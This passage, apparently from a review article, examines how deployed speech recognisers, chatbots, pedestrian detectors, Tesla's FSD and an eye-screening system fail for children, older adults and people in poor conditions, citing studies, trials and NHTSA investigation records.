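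Cohn and colleagues also found more errors when the voice was quieter, when its loudness varied more from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next (shimmer), and when silence made up a smaller share of the recording. The last result is surprising because people with dementia usually pause more. Speakers in this task had to pause after "Alexa", and the team suggests that people with dementia may have paused less there. One sentence in the paper's discussion gives the opposite relationship between silence and errors, so this result needs confirmation.

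A typical difference in any of these features (one standard deviation) changed the error rate by only 1 or 2 percentage points, while the gap between people with dementia and people without impairment was about 20 points. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps less precise pronunciation, which the study didn't measure. Turning up the microphone for quiet speakers is therefore unlikely to close it.

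The real gap may be larger, because the analysis left out remarks that weren't commands and four people with severe impairment, who had struggled to read the sentences. Participants also read from a script, so they didn't have to find their own words. Spontaneous speech might reveal a difference for people with mild impairment too. Cohn and colleagues found no significant difference for that group, although they cite an earlier study of read commands in which error rates were 27% for people with mild impairment and 22% for people without it.

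### Invented text in a health chatbot

van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic*, recorded more natural speech. Ten people aged 65 or over, all from a geriatric outpatient clinic in the Dutch city of Leiden, talked with a chatbot about matters such as pain, mobility and mood. The team tested eight recognisers on 199 short recordings, and on recordings of Dutch speakers aged 60 or over reading sentences aloud.

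The best recogniser, Whisper Large V3, had an error rate of 6% on the chatbot conversations and 3% on the read sentences, not counting errors in punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "uh". Other models' error rates on the conversations ranged from 8% to 36%. A version of Whisper that other researchers had trained further on speech from older Dutch speakers had an error rate of 14%, worse than several general models.

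A 6% error rate is encouraging for patients at a geriatric clinic, but the true rate may be somewhat higher. Van Dijk and colleagues made the reference transcripts by correcting the output of Whisper Large V3, so any mistake they overlooked was counted as correct. The recordings contain only 11 minutes of speech from ten people. The study had no younger group, so it can't measure an age gap.

Some strange failures also occurred despite low average error rates. When a patient answered a question about their health with "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), an older version of Whisper transcribed it as the Dutch for "thank you cordially for watching and until next time", a phrase that belongs at the end of an online video. Another model transcribed "good afternoon" as "I am curious". The replies were very short, so these inventions fit the account that models rely more on their priors when evidence is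 weak.

Word error rate was again a poor guide to which errors mattered. Whisper transcribed "roughly as usual" as "I think that it is as it always is", which has an error rate of 333%, although a doctor would learn the same thing from either. Transcribing "good afternoon" as "I am curious" gives a slightly lower error rate of 300% but loses the meaning completely.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier examined text that Whisper made up when transcribing people, including speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Tay and colleagues cite it for the finding that invented text often accompanies long stretches without speech. Aphasia can cause long pauses while a person searches for a word, so people with the disorder would be at particular risk of having invented text in their transcripts.

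Later results support the link with silence but show that silence isn't the only cause. The noise gaps in WildASR also led to invented text, but the invented text in Dutch replaced short replies. Cohn and colleagues' speakers with dementia had more errors even though their recordings contained less silence. The problem isn't limited to Whisper, since van Dijk and colleagues found transcripts with very high error rates from every model they tested. Chen and colleagues also mention frequent hallucinations with older Chinese speakers. But none of these studies compares the rate of invented text in older and younger adults, so it remains uncertain whether age itself increases the risk.

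### Pedestrian detectors and children

Pedestrian detectors locate people in camera images, and their miss rate is the share of people they fail to find. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the leading detectors of the time had clearly higher miss rates for children than for adults.

A later study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), made the same comparison with eight detectors and four collections of images. The miss rate averaged 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection, so a fault in one detector or one collection can't explain it.

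Children are smaller, which could explain some or all of the gap. A person of height $H$ at distance $Z$ has a height in the image of

$$h=\frac{fH}{Z},$$

where $f$ depends on the camera. Suppose that $f$ is 1,000 pixels and that a detector needs a person to be at least 50 pixels tall. It can then find an adult of 1.75 metres from 35 metres away, but a child of 1.10 metres from only 22 metres. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers the 13 metres between these points in a little under a second, so the detector would give that much less warning of the child.

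Differences in apparent size can produce a large gap in miss rates between children and adults, even if the detector misses both at the same rate when they appear the same size in the image. Suppose it misses 50% of people who look small and 10% of people who look large, whatever their age. If 70% of the children and 30% of the adults look small, it will miss 38% of the children and 22% of the adults, a gap of 16 points due entirely to size.

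Scarce training data on children could also cause a gap. A detector that has learned mostly from adults may fail to recognise a child's proportions, such as a larger head relative to the body, or a child's typical movements. A tester can rule out the effect of size by comparing children and adults who are equally tall in the image. Any remaining gap must have another cause, though not necessarily scarce data. Parked cars hide more of a short person, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) treats pose and partial blocking as separate sources of unfairness in pedestrian detection.

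*Bias Behind the Wheel* notes that children's bounding boxes tend to be smaller and compares the sizes of detected and missed pedestrians. This comparison can suggest that size is a cause, but only comparing children with adults who appear the same size in the image would show how much of the 20-point gap size explains. A sharper camera would help detect small figures, but if the cause is scarce training data, the remedy is to add more images of children.

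Miss rates for separate images don't measure how often cars would hit people, because a car's camera takes many images each second and the detector may detect a child in one image after missing them in the last. Some cars also have radar or laser sensors. The detectors in both studies are at least three years old, and newer ones may have a smaller gap. Still, the results are consistent enough that it would be unwise to assume a new detector detects children as reliably as adults unless someone has tested it.

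### Age combined with dialect, illness and noise

The evidence of an age gap in speech recognition is much stronger for children than for older adults. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which recognisers did worst on children, then teenagers, then older adults, and best on other adults, but it also cites one that found no effect of age. For older adults, the size of the gap varies so much between datasets that no single figure is meaningful. Dialect and illness can affect error rates more than age does.

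Dialect had a large effect in Chen and colleagues' recordings. The most accurate of three recognisers they trained on their own data got 20.7% of characters wrong for speakers without a regional accent, 33.0% for those with a light accent, 35.3% for a moderate one and 64.3% for a heavy one. All the speakers were aged between 75 and 85, so age can't explain this pattern. Error rates differed little by region alone, at 33.0% for southern speakers and 33.9% for northern ones.

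Researchers comparing older and younger Chinese speakers could easily mistake the effects of dialect for those of age if the older group had stronger accents. Tay and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing older speakers whose voices differed mainly because of age. Most systems had even higher error rates on a separate group of speakers with regional accents. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had an error rate of 62.5% on that group and 41.4% on the older speakers.

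There is weaker evidence that dialect raises error rates further for children. The Learning Agency thinks the effects of age and dialect probably compound each other. One study it lists found an error rate of about 19% for children aged 6 to 10 who spoke African American or Southern US English, which falls between the 18% and 21% found in the other studies of those ages. The studies also used different recognisers and recordings, so comparing them can't establish whether dialect adds to the error rate.

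Developmental conditions can affect error rates more than a child's exact age, just as dementia did among older adults. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* divided the children in the conversations from autism assessments by age, at 8 years, and by the severity of autism-related behaviour. Error rates were higher for children with more severe symptoms in both age groups, while younger and older children with similar severity had similar error rates. Using only two age groups could hide much of the steep fall in errors as children grow up, so these results may not conflict with that fall.

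Noise is the hardest of these factors to assess. According to The Learning Agency, children's error rates can double in conditions that raise adults' rates only moderately, but its overview doesn't name the study behind this. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) reports error rates for an extreme case, people speaking inside a loud MRI scanner. After one method of noise removal, the recogniser Qwen3 had an error rate of 33.3% for children aged about 7 to 9 and 8.3% for adults.

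These figures show that a large gap can remain after noise removal, but not whether noise widened it. Testing that would also require recordings of both groups in quiet conditions. The study also tested software that estimates a speaker's age. One model overestimated the children's ages by 17 to 23 years on average, so an assistant that used it to recognise children would have treated many of them as adults.

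Even when a study measures error rates for children and adults in both quiet and noise, which group appears more affected by noise could depend on whether the researcher compares absolute or relative increases in error. If a noisy fan raises the error rate from 5% to 10% for adults and from 20% to 35% for children, the relative increase is larger for adults (100% versus 75%), but the absolute increase is larger for children (15 percentage points versus 5).

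## Studies of people using assistants at home and in trials

People may respond to an assistant's errors by rephrasing, giving up, believing a wrong answer or leaving out a fact that the assistant needed. Tests on fixed recordings don't capture these reactions, so studies of live use can find failures that those tests miss, as well as errors that users correct themselves.

### Smart speakers in the homes of older adults

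For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang placed Amazon Echo Dot speakers in 15 homes in the Baltimore area for four weeks. The 19 participants were aged 66 to 94, and ten had never used a voice assistant.

Amazon's usage logs are a poor record of errors because an entry may contain no text when the smart speaker fails to pick up a request. Researchers therefore built a recorder that started when the device's blue light came on and ran for 10 seconds after it went off, so it also captured people's reactions to the answer. The recorder missed any request that didn't turn the light on, so the real number of failures may be somewhat higher.

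Of 2,552 exchanges, each made up of a request and Alexa's response, 632 (24.8%) contained an error.

| What went wrong | Errors | Fixed at the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Alexa captured the words correctly, but:** | | |
| acted on the wrong intention | 204 | 27% |
| could not carry out the request | 130 | 11% |
| did not respond | 57 | 18% |
| failed for an unknown reason | 15 | 27% |
| **Alexa did not capture the words correctly:** | | |
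| missed the request | 69 | 36% |
| produced a wrong transcript | 40 | 35% |
| caught only part of the request | 29 | 28% |
| woke up by mistake | 15 | 7% |
| interrupted the user | 1 | 100% |
| **The user:** | | |
| said the wrong wake word, such as "Alexis" | 49 | 31% |
| did not finish the request | 23 | 57% |

Nearly two thirds of the errors (406) happened after Alexa had captured the words correctly, so a test of speech recognition would have counted those requests as successes. Only 40 errors came from a wrong transcript.

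Reminders were a common source of trouble. Participants often answered a ringing reminder with "Thank you" or "I got it", but Alexa usually stopped only for specific commands such as "Stop" or "Cancel". Of the 88 failed exchanges about reminders, 69 were attempts to silence one. A 73-year-old woman told Alexa twice that she had taken her medicine, and the reminder kept ringing until she said "Cancel the alert".

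Other errors were harder to spot. When a man asked about the education of Joe Biden's father, who was also called Joe Biden, Alexa named the universities the son had attended. Someone who didn't know the correct answer could easily have believed Alexa's.

The number of errors varied greatly between homes. Two participants had 182 and 108 errors, together almost half the total, while two homes had only one each. The two participants with the most errors may simply have used the speaker more, but their habits clearly affected the overall figures. The participants were also volunteers, mostly healthy and without speech impairments, and the study had no younger group for comparison. The 24.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate for older adults in general.

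### How people noticed and repaired errors

Of the 632 errors, 620 disrupted the conversation. People reacted aloud or tried to correct the problem in 495 of these cases. They gave no sign of noticing the other 125 (about a fifth), although some may have noticed and let the error pass.

People most often responded to errors by repeating or rewording their request, which they did after 373 errors. They moved on after 193. Alexa asked for clarification or offered an alternative after only 29 errors, but people resolved these more often than the ones they had to repair alone. This fits the theory that asking is worthwhile when the input is incomplete. Mahmood and colleagues also cite earlier research in which too many corrections made people think less of an assistant.

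The 632 errors came from 346 separate problems, and people eventually solved 160 of those problems (46%). The share of errors followed by a successful attempt was lower, at a quarter, because each failed retry counted as another error. People made no second attempt at 108 problems. The first retry solved 45% of the other 238, and the second retry solved 30% of those that people were still trying to fix.

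These figures also give a rough error rate per request. People made about 2,106 separate requests, not counting 446 retries. About 16% of these requests failed at first, and about 9% were never resolved. A test on fixed recordings can estimate the initial failure rate, but the unresolved rate depends on how persistent people are.

In interviews, participants blamed themselves for errors more often than they blamed the device. One said, "I could have been stumbling because I do that sometimes." A company that relies on complaints to find problems may therefore receive few from the users its assistant misunderstands most.

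### Whether practice or a language model helped

Error rates in the four weeks were 26.5%, 21.7%, 26.6% and 21.5%, so they did not fall steadily with experience. People didn't become clearly better at fixing errors either. They may still have learned something that the error rates don't reflect, since confident users might try harder requests and the team introduced a new feature in the third week. But people showed no clear improvement on simple tasks.

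The new feature connected Alexa to ChatGPT-3.5 and let people ask follow-up questions without repeating the wake word. Only four households used it, for 64 requests. One man who did not use it called it "too complicated, too cumbersome". About 31% of the requests failed, compared with 43% of the factual questions put to ordinary Alexa. Even if all the requests were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would run from about −1 to 24 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

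The language model used the context of the conversation. One woman asked for help falling asleep, then asked why she should keep her room dark. The speaker cut her off before she could add "to help with sleep", but the answer was still about sleep.

ChatGPT didn't solve the problem of timing. Three times, the smart speaker caused an error by cutting a request short, and nobody repaired any of these errors. One participant said, "I think I wasn't thinking fast enough." In the team's earlier laboratory study of younger adults, partly captured requests led to a breakdown about 9% of the time. Three cases are too few for a firm comparison, but they suggest that a fixed time limit may be a greater obstacle for people who speak slowly. People also had trouble ending the conversation, which the team blames on the Alexa feature, not ChatGPT.

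ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would probably understand "I took my medicine". Even if a better model had prevented all 406 errors that occurred after Alexa captured the words correctly, the other 226 (about 9% of exchanges) would remain, so problems with hearing and timing would still matter.

Some useful functions, such as spoken reminders, barely depend on speech recognition. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a long-term case study of Alexa use in Down syndrome, reports that 1,280 of 1,350 spoken reminders led to the intended action, including all 270 medication reminders. A case study can't show how many of these actions would have happened without the reminders. Conversations were less successful, because Alexa often lost the context between turns.

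### How children repair conversations with robots

When a voice assistant misunderstands children, they often repeat themselves, speak louder, reword the request or add detail, according to earlier research summarised in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026). Parents frequently rephrase the request or take over. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) describes children who broke requests to Google Assistant or Siri into parts until they found a version that worked.

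In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten children aged 4 to 6 a storytelling robot to use at home for eight days. The robot told short stories built around new words and asked questions about them. Speech recognition errors sometimes made it say goodbye and shut down when a child had asked for another story, or imply that a correct answer was wrong. One four-year-old with a speech delay said that the robot "doesn't want to talk to me", partly because one such error had denied him a story.

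Parents reported that their children began to speak more slowly, loudly and clearly. The children also used longer sentences, after the researchers told families this would help. Errors were especially common in noisy rooms, so some families moved the robot from the living room to a bedroom or told siblings to be quiet. A researcher who recorded the robot only before these changes would have overestimated its later difficulties and missed the work families did to make it usable.

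Five children said the robot understood them well or very well, two said partly and one said not at all. On average, the children recognised 2.6 more of their four target words at the end than at the start, so the robot may have been useful despite its errors. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how many of those words they would have learned without the robot.

Antony and colleagues describe the kinds of breakdown but give no overall failure rate. As a rough comparison, *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews work on recordings from American homes in which word error rates for children's speech ranged from 21% to 111%. These rates can't be used to calculate how often conversations fail, because a robot may respond sensibly despite a bad transcript, or badly even when the transcript is accurate.

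Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) studied what children do when a robot keeps failing in *Calling for Backup*. They asked 59 children aged 8 to 10 in Portuguese schools to tell a robot to call the researcher back into the room. A hidden operator made the robot reply that it did not understand, up to three times in a row, before it agreed.

When the robot failed, the children repeated the request, simplified it, made it more specific or spoke more slowly. Some changed "Call the researcher" to "Could you call the researcher, please?" As the failures continued, the children went from confused to frustrated, and many stopped talking to the robot or looked for the researcher themselves. Adults in an earlier version of the experiment mostly gave up only after the third failure and did not go looking for the researcher.

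Looking for an adult was sensible, since the children's goal was to get the researcher back. The experiment can't show which way of rephrasing works best, because the operator would have rejected all of them. The three failures also took only 36 seconds on average, so longer use might have led to different behaviour.

An earlier part of the session tested how children respond when a robot interrupts them. Of 25 children whom the robot cut off with a new question, 21 answered the new question and only two continued their original answer. Real assistants may therefore get no sign that they have cut a child off, and the child may never supply the missing words.

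In *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025), a Pepper robot often failed to understand pupils, or understood only part of what they said. It did better in a quiz where pupils judged whether statements were true or false. Error rates on short utterances were high in WildASR, but those recordings could contain almost any short phrase. In a quiz with two possible answers, the system has far fewer possibilities to distinguish.

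### How users rescue a poor transcript

A wrong transcript does less harm if the user finds out what the system heard. In *Tinker Tales* (2026), a storytelling system for children, speech recognition transcribed a child's description of a lion as "It a lying". The system asked whether the lion was a liar, and the child replied that the lion was friendly and funny. Another child objected, "I didn't say soda," when an invented soda appeared in the story. When a child's sentence broke off after "scared and", the system asked what came next.

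In all these cases, the reply revealed the error or asked for the missing words. A robot that responds to every answer with "Great job!" gives a child no such clue. An assistant that repeats the important part of a request can therefore help the user catch an error before an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

Showing the whole transcript also reveals errors, but it can interrupt conversations that are going well. *Should robots display what they hear?* studied people talking to a robot that displayed a transcript of what it heard. When they saw a mistake in the transcript, they sometimes stopped to correct it, even though they had treated the robot's behaviour as appropriate until then.

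Language models can sometimes respond suitably to a bad transcript without the user's help. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes a guessing game in which a preschool child with language difficulties said "tigel" for "tiger". The speech recogniser produced "dig", but the robot still said, "Almost correct!" The reply suited the child's attempt, but this may have been luck. If the robot encourages children after any wrong answer, it would say the same to a child who guessed "spade". It might also say "Almost correct!" to a child who said "tiger" perfectly but was misheard.

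These examples help to explain why word error rate can be a good guide in one setting and a poor one in another. In the bank experiment by Haq and colleagues, recognisers with fewer errors generally produced more correct requests, but the researchers used the same language model to interpret every transcript. In the older adults' homes, most failures occurred because Alexa misinterpreted words it had captured correctly, so a better recogniser would have done little for those requests.

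### When people leave out medical details

Someone who leaves out an important symptom may never notice the omission, whereas a user who notices a misheard word can correct it. Researchers led by the University of Oxford tested how much such omissions matter in a randomised trial published in February 2026. The trial had 1,298 UK participants and used ten medical scenarios, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. Participants had to identify a possible cause of the symptoms and choose what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

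The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a study in which some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any other source, such as an internet search. The people with chatbots did not make better decisions than the control group. Models that had done well on standard medical tests did much worse when people used them, so a lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain the poor results.

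The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers (Nature Asia, 2026). Across the trial, small differences in wording led to very different answers. Many replies mixed good and bad advice, and participants struggled to tell which was which.

One scenario described a young man who developed a severe headache after a night out. If a user mentions the headache and the drinking but not that the pain began suddenly, a hangover seems a reasonable explanation. But a sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. Even if the chatbot mentions both possibilities, the user still has to recognise which advice to follow.

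A good result therefore depends on what the user says, what the model answers and what the user does with the answer. In an invented example, users supply the essential facts 70% of the time, the model then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and users follow it 70% of the time. All three go right in only 47% of cases, so a model could score 95% on complete exam questions and be far less useful to the public. A better model could raise the first percentage by asking about missing symptoms and the last by giving clearer advice.

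The trial had far more participants than the home studies, but they were reading about someone else's symptoms. This could have made the task easier, because doctors had already written down the relevant facts and participants only had to pass them on. It could also have made the task harder, because a real patient can check whether their neck is stiff when a chatbot asks, but a participant can't answer if the scenario doesn't mention it. People who fear for their own health may also take more care over what they type, or panic and leave out more.

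Participants took part online, so the sample probably underrepresented people who rarely use computers. The models are also old, and newer ones may generate better questions.

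## Crash investigations and other records from deployed systems

A driver whose car can no longer detect the road may have only a few seconds to notice and brake, while a chatbot user has time to question doubtful advice. The fullest public record of the driving problem is a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system. Records from eye clinics in Thailand and robotaxis in San Francisco cover systems that instead rejected a poor input or stopped and sent a query about it.

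### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road ahead.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system on 17 October 2024. Carmakers have to report certain crashes involving such systems. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four reports of Teslas that crashed after driving into sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

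The investigation covers only part of bad-weather driving. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), its first list of questions to Tesla, excludes conditions that a car can overcome with its own equipment, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, which is required before a recall (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, 2026, citing Reuters). By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. The investigation had grown from about 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million, partly because newer models had come onto the road.

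### A warning that came too late

NHTSA first described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026 it narrowed this to FSD's degradation detection, the part of the system that checks whether the cameras' view is still good enough. This part allegedly fails to detect when the cameras are impaired, or fails to warn the driver properly.

How early a warning has to come depends on the car's speed $v$, the driver's reaction time $t_r$ and the braking deceleration $a$. To stop before a stationary obstacle, the driver needs the warning at least

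$$t=t_r+\frac{v}{2a}$$

before the car would reach it. At 100 kilometres per hour (27.8 metres per second), with a reaction time of 2 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, that is 4 seconds. A warning 1 second before impact would arrive too late for this driver even to touch the brake.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD gave no alert, or none until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An image can show no car either because the road is empty or because fog hides the road. A system that only looks for cars would treat the two cases alike, so it also needs to estimate separately how far it can see.

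An attentive driver could still brake even if the system gave no warning. But NHTSA suspected from the start that some drivers did not realise they had to decide whether conditions were suitable for FSD. Tesla's public messages may have contributed. *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* (Krisher, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the agency asked Tesla to revisit these messages because they suggested that its cars could drive themselves, while its manuals required supervision. Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, later raised concern that Tesla was promoting FSD to drowsy drivers, who are less able to take over.

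### Tesla's update and the crashes it might have affected

Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, and identified no such effect on the other six. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, because an earlier alert could give the driver time to brake from 100 to 60 kilometres per hour but not to avoid the impact. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it published a second summary with the same title and date, which extended its concerns to the updated system and listed six more recent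 incidents to examine.

There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. For example, a search for crashes in fog would miss a recording that nobody had labelled as foggy. NHTSA's account gives no indication that Tesla hid crashes deliberately.

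In April 2025, Tesla also said it had developed "direct photon counting", which would eliminate the effect of glare on its cameras. Judging by the name, the software reads the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed image. That could help if the processing was discarding detail. But it couldn't recover detail where the sun had driven part of the sensor to its maximum reading, or reveal a car whose light never gets through the fog to the lens.

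### What the regulator asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, it asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long FSD takes to detect that its view is obscured, and how long after that it alerts the driver. Together with the car's speed, these numbers would show whether a driver could stop in time. If FSD could detect a stopped car only 60 metres away in fog, a driver at 100 kilometres per hour would reach it in about 2 seconds, half the time needed in the earlier example.

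In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asks why Tesla did this and requests any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

False alarms are one possible reason, although Tesla hasn't publicly explained the change. Suppose the cameras are impaired in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector alerts the driver in 95% of impaired minutes and 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in ten would be correct. Drivers would soon learn to ignore a loud red warning. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but make it miss more real cases or report them later. The agency asks Tesla for the numbers of correct alerts, false alerts and misses. It also asks about any trade-offs Tesla observed when it tried to reduce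 false detections and needless braking in poor visibility.

NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. One is Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe such a claim have less reason to take over when fog sets in.

The request that attracted the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had already given it to the agency, which now wants the related messages, test records and technical reports. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) speculates that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detected things that cameras missed. That may be right, but the contents are not public. Investigators have the document and consider it relevant to Tesla's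 understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, which is more informative than the title.

On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved Tesla's deadline from 12 August to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, individual crashes and Tesla's tests. Answers to the requests for mileage, detection distances and the reasons for the softer alert were still due on 12 August. The memo is the latest public filing in the case, which remained open without a recall.

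The answers may never become public. With its first response, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential "in perpetuity" (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). A later response has no public version because Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla argues that disclosure would help competitors, but confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check the company's analysis, including the figure of three crashes out of nine.

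### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Tesla removed the front radar from its cars in 2021. Musk has argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He also claims that radar added more noise than useful signal once Tesla's vision was good enough.

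The comparison with human eyes supports the claim that a car can drive with cameras in conditions people can handle. It doesn't show that cameras are the safest choice, since people also crash in fog. A dazzled person usually knows it and can squint, lower the visor or slow down. The issue in the nine crashes is whether FSD can also recognize when its vision is impaired and respond.

Musk's argument about noise is stronger. An unreliable extra input can make a real system worse, even though an ideal system could ignore the radar whenever it was unhelpful. Older car radars are poor at measuring how high an object is, so an overhead sign can look like a stopped car in the lane. A system that relies on the radar may brake for the sign, while one that has learned to ignore such echoes may also ignore a real stopped car.

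The argument for radar is that it can work in conditions that impair cameras. Typical car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, far larger than fog droplets, so fog scatters them much less than it scatters visible light. Low sun doesn't dazzle radar either. Cars also reflect radar well, and in the additional crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might have helped less with the pedestrian, since a person reflects much less of the signal.

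Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is a less certain backup in fog or dust, because both scatter laser light much as they scatter visible light. Jalopnik therefore overstates lidar's reliability when it claims that the conditions that impair FSD's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar. Lidar has a clearer advantage in darkness because it supplies its own light.

A second sensor could also improve the warning. If radar detects a vehicle 40 metres ahead and the cameras show nothing there, the disagreement is evidence that one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before determining which. A camera-only system has to detect problems with its cameras from images that those problems may have degraded. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy a system gains from combining sensors.

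Musk conceded part of this in messages that Electrek's editor published, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". But Musk added that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar would make the car less safe. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. If so, Musk's first objection no longer applies, and the remaining dispute is about cost and how well Tesla could combine the two sensors. Tesla could settle much of it by publishing tests of the same software with and without a modern radar in fog and glare.

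A camera-only car would not have the defect NHTSA describes if it reliably detected when its cameras could not see and warned the driver in time. The agency hasn't alleged that cars need radar.

### What nine crashes can establish

The crashes show that, on public roads, FSD can keep driving when glare or dust impairs the cameras, with a late warning to the driver or none. Laboratory tests on degraded images had already shown that models can give confident answers about things they can't see. The investigation adds evidence that a safeguard built for this situation failed repeatedly in cars that people had bought. A few well-documented cases are enough to provide that evidence, and one death justifies looking for a remedy.

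They can't show how often it happens. A failure rate needs a denominator:

$$\text{crash rate}=\frac{\text{crashes with FSD on in poor visibility}}{\text{miles driven with FSD on in poor visibility}}.$$

Nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in such conditions, so the crash rate is unknown. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles if FSD had driven 10 million miles, but 0.009 per million if it had driven 1 billion. Even with the exact mileage, the rate would be uncertain because nine is a small count. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 4 to 17, and missing reports could push the true figure higher.

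The mileage that NHTSA requested won't fill this gap by itself, because the agency asked for monthly totals by driving mode and car model, not by visibility. Tesla could probably estimate some of the missing figures if it kept the time, place and direction of each trip. It could then use the sun's position to work out when a car was driving into low sun, and weather records to make a rough estimate of driving in fog. Mileage driven through blowing dust would be much harder to estimate.

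Overall safety figures can hide a high crash rate in poor visibility. Suppose that human drivers have 1 crash per million miles in clear conditions and 3 in poor visibility, while an assisted car has 0.5 and 10. If 1% of miles are driven in poor visibility, the overall rates are 1.02 for human drivers and about 0.6 for the assisted car. The car would look much safer overall despite crashing more than three times as often in poor visibility. Tesla's actual overall figures are also in dispute. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), the senator cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind the company's safety claims weak and misleading.

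A fair comparison of FSD with human drivers would need the same kinds of road, the same visibility and the same definition of a crash. It would also have to account for what the driver does while using FSD. Crash counts understate how often FSD alone would have failed, because they leave out failures where the driver took over in time. Drivers may also switch FSD off as fog thickens, which would leave it with the easier driving.

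In 2024 the agency counted crashes in which FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the collision, and in 2026 it shortened this window to 15 seconds. If a driver took control from FSD 20 seconds before a collision, the crash would count under the first rule but not the second. Researchers who compare crash counts from the two requests would have to correct for this.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

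A system can avoid acting on a bad image by rejecting it, but this can cause other problems, as a Google eye-screening project in Thailand showed. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied the system in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). The system checked photographs taken by nurses for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It could assess a patient's photographs within minutes, while patients had previously waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to do so.

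The developers designed the system to reject poor photographs so that it wouldn't give unreliable results. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many of the clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small. The photographs came out dim or blurred, and nurses spent time retaking them.

The proportion of patients affected could be higher than 21%, because an examination normally includes both eyes. If each patient had one photograph per eye and the rejections were independent, 38% of patients would have at least one rejected image ($1-0.79^2$). The true figure is probably lower, because small pupils and cataracts are likely to affect both eyes.

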